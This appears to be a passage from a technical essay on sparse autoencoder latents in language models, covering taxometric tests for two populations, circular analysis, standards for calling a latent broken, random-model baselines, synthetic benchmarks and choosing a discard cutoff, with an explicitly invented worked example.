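Matching latents across runs by their encoder directions would remove the decoder from the matching score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches latents by encoder and by decoder separately. But an encoder-based matching score depends on the encoder, as does the alignment score. Interpretability also depends on the encoder, which determines when a latent fires.

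A simpler option is to drop the alignment score and keep decoder-based MCS and interpretability, which have no vector in common. Two taxometric procedures need only two indicators. One, MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), sorts the latents by one score and places a series of cuts. At each cut, it subtracts the other score's average below the cut from its average above. If there are two groups, the difference is largest near the cut that best separates them, whereas on a single normal continuum it is smallest in the middle. In that case, if the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 0.8 standard deviations for a cut at the median and 1.2 for a cut two standard deviations away.

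The other procedure is MAXSLOPE, which Grove derives mathematically in *The maxslope taxometric procedure*. It fits a curve of one indicator against the other and relates the curve's steepest point to the best cut, so it is a formal way to look for a step.

MCS and interpretability could be correlated within a group even without a shared vector. For example, a latent that received few training updates might have both a poor encoder and a poor decoder. Researchers can check for this by computing the correlation among latents well inside each peak, where nearly all should belong to the same group. If MCS and interpretability differ strongly between the peaks but are almost unrelated within them, that is evidence for two populations. Toffalini and colleagues point out that a continuum can hardly produce this combination, because any score that separates its two ends well must also vary with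 position between them.

### Circular analysis

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means forming groups from a dataset and then using the same data to test whether the groups differ. The statistician Leo Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with 200 values from a single normal distribution. A clustering algorithm divides the values into two groups, and an ordinary t-test then gives p-values that are much too small.

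Splitting a single population at its median guarantees that the two halves have different averages, and the difference can be large. In a normal distribution, the averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, which gives a t-statistic of about 19 for 200 values.

The error is worst when the evidence for groups is weak. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated data, clustered it, and computed ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference 37% of the time when there were no real groups, 86% when the groups were moderately distinct, and 91% when they were clearly distinct.

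Few researchers would compare the two groups on the score they used to split them, but comparing them on a related score has a similar problem. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of $\rho$, splitting latents at the median of one score produces two groups whose averages on the other differ by $1.6\rho$ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.65, like the one between alignment and MCS, gives a difference of 1.04 standard deviations even if there is only one population. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents, even a correlation of 0.01 would typically give a difference 2.5 times its standard error. A significant difference between the groups therefore shows only that the scores are correlated.

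Some of that correlation may come from noise the two scores share. Suppose a judge's accuracy is 0.8 for every latent, and a researcher splits the latents by whether the judge got at least 12 of 14 test passages right. On those passages, the expected averages are 0.90 for the upper group and 0.72 for the lower one. An explanation-quality score based on the same passages would probably show part of this difference too. On 14 new passages, the expected average would be 0.80 for both groups.

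The simplest remedy for shared noise is to test the groups on new data. Splitting the measurements also works. For firing frequency, a researcher can assign each passage of text at random to one of two sets, form the groups from the first set and test them on the second. This is a simple form of data thinning, which *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) describes as testing clusters on a part of the data independent of the part that selected them. Splitting the latents into two halves does not work, because a researcher who chooses the cutoff on one half must still use the other half's scores to assign its latents to groups.

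Scores computed from weights are harder to split into independent measurements. Researchers can define the groups using MCS against one training run and test them using MCS against another. This prevents chance properties of a single comparison run from affecting both scores, but both scores still use the same decoder directions.

When new data are unavailable, a selective test can account for the clusters having been found in the same data. It compares the observed difference between two clusters with the differences chance could have produced, counting only cases in which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters. The p-value is large if the algorithm would still return those clusters when they are farther apart but not when they are closer together. In Hivert and colleagues' example, a test of this kind gave valid p-values. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds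 a little randomness to the clustering, which makes the test more powerful while still using all the data.

Selective tests can correct for a split that a clustering algorithm made out of noise. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm set to find three clusters cuts one of two true groups in half. The halves have very different sample averages but the same population average, so an ordinary test would give a false positive.

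The null hypothesis of a selective test is usually that the two clusters have the same true average. Even if latents vary in quality along a continuum, the upper cluster has a higher true average than the lower one, so the test should reject the null hypothesis. Hivert and colleagues therefore also propose a test for more than one peak, to check whether a continuum connects the clusters. A similar check for a second measurement is to compute it on new data in several slices along the score and look for a sudden jump.

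## Deciding whether the lower group is broken

A jump in interpretability at the valley would show that the two groups of latents differ in kind, but both could still be useful. One group might detect single words and the other broad topics. To call the lower group broken, a researcher has to say what a working latent should do, then show that the latents in that group don't do it.

### Five meanings of "broken"

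A researcher might call a latent broken for any of these reasons:

- It never fires on any text.
- Removing it changes neither the reconstruction nor the model's predictions.
- SAEs trained from other seeds contain no match for it.
- No short explanation predicts when it fires.
- Its direction does not match any feature that the model represents.

A latent that never fires also has no effect when removed and leaves nothing to explain. Among latents that do fire, one that fails by one standard can easily pass by another.

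Some latents with very large effects have no match in other runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much the model's predictions worsened when each latent was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

The cause is a single direction that carries 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations at the layer studied, because a few tokens have enormous values along it. An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is $(12, 0, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ can reproduce it, but so can a pair with directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, each firing at strength 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might learn $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0,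 -0.8)$. The cosine between a latent from the first pair and one from the second is only 0.36, so neither pair would count as reappearing in the other run.

Removing one latent from a pair does a lot of damage because the other's sideways part is no longer canceled. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the top latents' contributions did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

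TopK doesn't favor the single latent, but a penalty on the size of the responses does, since the pair fires with a total strength of 20 and the single latent with 12. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction accuracy hardly changed. The original top latents were necessary for the reconstruction, but the way they divided it up was arbitrary.

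This seems to conflict with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that removing unstable latents does little damage. But only about 1% of live latents share the dominant direction, so most unstable latents probably don't. The GPT-2 SAEs also differed: Delisle and Tan trained 3,072 latents on 5 million tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained 16,384 latents on 1 billion. Ranking the latents in the larger SAEs by effect would show whether the most important ones are unstable there too.

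A latent's explanation can also fail to match its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave Gemma 2 latents two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its decoder promotes. The output score measures how strongly the model favors those promoted tokens when the latent is amplified. Few latents scored high on both. A latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it steered the model toward fluent sentences about hair.

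Reproducibility correlates somewhat better with how well latents match known concepts. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines SAEs for a model that predicts protein structures. Among 735 latents, each the best match for a known biological concept in one layer, reproducibility across seeds correlated at 0.51 with how well the latent recovered the concept. In a wider set of latents with similar firing frequencies, those with reproducibility of at least 0.5 were about twice as likely to recover a known concept. Reproducibility is therefore useful for deciding which latents to study first, but a simpler score that needs only one SAE predicted interpretability at least as well.

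### Frequent latents that looked like artifacts

Latents at the high end of the firing-frequency histogram are also suspect. Each latent in an SAE is supposed to fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, often with no obvious meaning. Researchers have proposed adding penalties to the loss to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training by itself creates dense latents, which they defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. When they removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The results were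 the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that each one is a good unit of description. The arbitrary pairs that Delisle and Tan found also depend on a real direction in the activations, and removing that direction from the training data made the top-ranked latents much more reproducible. Similarly, most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent's response can't be negative and the SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of a line. The line may be a property of the model even though the division into two latents comes from the SAE.

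Better evidence comes from what particular dense latents do. Sun and colleagues found some that track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others that promote words beginning with a certain letter. In another group, more than a fifth of each latent's encoder weight lies in a few directions that have little direct influence on which token the model predicts. These latents are hard to explain from the text that activates them, so an automatic interpretability score would probably count many of them as failures. But removing one of them changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions far more than removing random latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers fixed the scaling in the model's final normalization step, which suggests that the model uses this latent's direction to adjust its confidence.

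Other latents in the same group had almost no effect, and Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The title's claim is therefore too strong for dense latents in general, but the study shows that frequent firing and the lack of a simple explanation are poor reasons to discard a latent.

### High interpretability scores from random models

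The opposite mistake is to trust a latent because a language model can explain it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then scored 100 latents from each SAE.

The scores for the largest model were similar with trained and random weights. The scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in smaller models.

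Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure already present in text. A latent that fires on one word would then score well without reflecting anything the model learned. Their measure of how many different tokens activate a latent supports this. Latents in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

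The result concerns averages, so it does not show that any particular latent in a trained model is meaningless. But it does mean we need to compare a latent's score with scores from a random model. If 60% of the trained model's latents and 50% of the random model's latents score above 0.8, a score above 0.8 multiplies the odds that a latent came from the trained model by only 1.2.

Korznikov and colleagues tested other scores in a similar way, by holding parts of the SAE at random values. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at concentrating a known concept in one latent in only 21 of 30, and at changing one fact without disturbing others in only 20 of 30. These tests can detect learning, but a good result on one of them is weak evidence that an SAE has learned.

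### What synthetic data can settle

The fifth standard, matching a true feature, requires a list of the true features, which doesn't exist for a language model. *SynthSAEBench* generates artificial activations from a known list of 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some of these features fire together more often than chance, and others can fire only when a more general feature does. A researcher can train an SAE on these activations, compute any score that needs no text, and check whether the latents under the lower peak are the ones that match no true feature.

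Data of this kind can also show that a split between recovered and unrecovered features does not require two populations. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to 6%, so they did not form separate common and rare groups. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all from the most frequent end. If frequency alone determined which features an SAE recovered, 8% would correspond to those active on at least 3% of inputs.

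Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a latent matches a true feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction among the designs compared but matched the true features poorly.

Synthetic data cannot show that the same relation holds in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* assumes every feature is a single direction, and it is not known how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so the most accurate reconstruction may require latents that mix several features. Such a latent would not match any one feature even if training worked perfectly, because the dictionary is too small.

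TopK's advantage on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data did not carry over to real activations. When the synthetic features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. On real activations, TopK SAEs with random parts remained competitive with fully trained ones, as was also true of the other designs.

Synthetic data is most useful for ruling scores out. If a score cannot separate matched from unmatched latents in synthetic data where every feature is a direction, we have little reason to trust it in a language model. Automatic interpretability can't be tested this way because synthetic activations have no accompanying text to explain.

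### A procedure, applied to an invented dictionary

In an invented example, an SAE has 20,000 latents in 768 dimensions. Their MCS scores against a second run have peaks near 0.25 and 0.9 and a valley at 0.6, and 8,000 latents score below the valley.

One check is to redraw the histogram on other reasonable scales. If the valley disappears, the formula may have created it, and there is no reason yet to treat the latents as two groups. Converting the cosines to angles multiplies the density by 0.97 at the lower peak, 0.80 at the valley and 0.44 at the upper peak. If both peaks were four times as high as the valley, they would now be 4.8 and 2.2 times as high, so there are still two peaks.

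**Dead latents** never fire, so a researcher can remove them without changing any output on ordinary text. If the lower peak disappears without them, it consisted of dead latents. Here 3,000 latents, all in the lower group, never fire on 10 million tokens, but 400 of them fire on 100 million tokens, so those 400 are rare rather than dead. Removing the other 2,600 leaves 5,400 live latents in the lower group, 31% of all live latents, and moves the lower peak from 0.25 to 0.35.

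**A researcher can compare the scores with a null built for that type of score.** For MCS, the null is a set of random directions with the same mean and covariance as the activations. For automatic interpretability, it is an SAE trained on a model with random weights. For crosscoder norms, it could be a crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model, where any latent that looks exclusive to one copy must be an artifact. If the lower peak matches the null, its latents can't be distinguished from chance. In the example, half the null scores fall below 0.22, but only 2% of the live latents do, so at most 4% of live latents, or about 700, can follow the null. The other 4,700 or so latents in the lower group have some resemblance to a latent in the other run.

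**Change the training.** For each new setting, the researcher trains two SAEs from different seeds and compares them with each other:

| Setting | Lower group as a share of live latents |
|---|---|
| Original, several pairs of seeds | 29–33% |
| Twice as many training tokens | 30% |
| Half as many latents | 24% |
| Twice as many latents | 38% |
| Added penalty on response size | 12% |

The share of latents in the lower group does not vary widely between seeds. If it did, the histogram from any single pair would mean little. It also does not fall steadily with longer training; a steady fall would probably mean the latents were unfinished. The share does grow with dictionary size, which suggests that some latents divide up information that fewer could represent.

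The result of changing the loss matters most. If the group shrinks and the reconstruction stays equally good, as in Delisle and Tan's experiment, the original loss had led to an arbitrary choice among equivalent solutions. If the reconstruction gets worse, the group may have carried information. The L1 penalty nearly eliminated unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, but it also lowered the variance explained. In the example, the reconstruction stays the same, so more than half of the lower group comes from an arbitrary choice.

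If an independent measure jumps at the valley, that suggests two populations, while a steady slope across the whole range suggests a continuum. The researcher scores the interpretability of 400 latents in each of five slices, from the lowest MCS to the highest, and gets averages of 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.12 per latent, each average has a standard error of 0.006, so the slope is real and there is no sign of a jump. Latents from the random-weight model average 0.79, so those in the lower group are about as explainable as latents from a model that has learned nothing. Latents in the lower group also fire less often, and comparing only latents with similar frequencies reduces the difference between the groups from 0.05 to 0.03.

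The independent measure has to be reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE. For automatic interpretability, two SAEs' average scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be trustworthy. A single latent's score is much noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 when there are 14 test passages and the true accuracy is 0.8.

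Chanin also found that scores for spurious correlation removal, one of the tests whose results partly favoured aligned training, often fell as SAEs trained for longer. When the test removed many latents, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse. These findings make the test a poor choice for this step and weaken its evidence for aligned training.

**Removing each group shows how much it affects the model's loss.** The latents removed from each group should have the same total number of firings. If removing the lower group raises the loss as much as removing the upper one, the lower group is not broken in the sense of having no effect. Removing all 5,400 lower-group latents raises the loss by 0.05, compared with 0.40 for upper-group latents with the same total number of firings. But 60 of the 5,400 cause 0.04 of that 0.05, and all 60 partly share the direction with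 the most variance.

A researcher should repeat the test without setting latents to zero, since zeroing can itself cause the damage. Delisle and Tan instead replaced each latent's responses with random draws from its other responses. In GPT-2, 4% of the top 50 latents had a match in another run when they replaced responses at every token, compared with 83% when they did so only where the latent fired. The second method gave 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B. Which latents count as important can therefore depend on what replaces them.

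Removing a subspace before retraining, as Sun and colleagues did, would not work here, because 5,400 latents can easily span all 768 dimensions.

The original 8,000 latents need more than one label. The 2,600 dead ones are broken by almost any standard. The 60 with large effects are necessary for this SAE's reconstruction but poor candidates for individual study. Most of the remaining 5,340 have weak effects and explanations no better than chance structure would give. They may still represent a region of activation space that other runs represent with different directions, so a researcher should keep them when reconstructing activations but be reluctant to interpret them individually.

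### Where to put the cutoff

Suppose the tests do reveal a broken group, and a researcher wants to discard it by score. The bottom of the valley is rarely the best cutoff, because it ignores the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $D$ be the cost of discarding a good latent and $K$ the cost of keeping a broken one. If a latent with score $s$ has probability $g(s)$ of being good, discarding it costs $g(s)D$ on average and keeping it costs $(1-g(s))K$. Discarding is cheaper when

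$$g(s) < \frac{K}{K+D}$$

If both groups are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, their means are $d$ apart with midpoint $m$, and a share $q$ of the latents is broken, the cutoff is

$$s^* = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\ln\frac{qK}{(1-q)D}$$

For example, suppose 30% of latents are broken with a mean score of 0.4, the rest have a mean of 0.8, and $\sigma$ is 0.12. The valley is then at 0.55.

| Costs | Cutoff | Good latents discarded | Broken latents kept |
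|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding a good one costs 20 times as much | 0.46 | 0.2% | 30% |
| Equal | 0.57 | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Keeping a broken one costs 20 times as much | 0.68 | 15% | 1.0% |

A researcher searching a dictionary for any latent related to deception should use a low cutoff, because the search can't find a discarded latent, while checking a useless one takes only a few minutes. Someone choosing ten latents to steer a model that the public will use should set a high cutoff. Both should estimate $g(s)$ from latents they have checked by other means, since the membership probabilities from a mixture fit don't show which component is broken.

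The cutoff also depends on what the researcher means by a good latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole SAEs and finds almost no correlation (rank correlation −0.07) between an SAE's average interpretability and how much selecting the right latents improves its steering. A cutoff that keeps explainable latents may not improve steering.

If the second measure rises gradually with the score, any cutoff is a matter of convenience, and keeping the score itself is better. Splitting a normally distributed score at its median reduces its correlation with another measure by a fifth. Arad and colleagues tried several cutoffs on the output score when steering the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. At layer 31, the steering score was 0.387 with no filter, and 0.401, 0.415, 0.454 and 0.470 with cutoffs of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. No sudden improvement marks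 a boundary, so researchers who need ten latents can take the ten with the highest output scores, and those comparing latents can use the score as a continuous variable.
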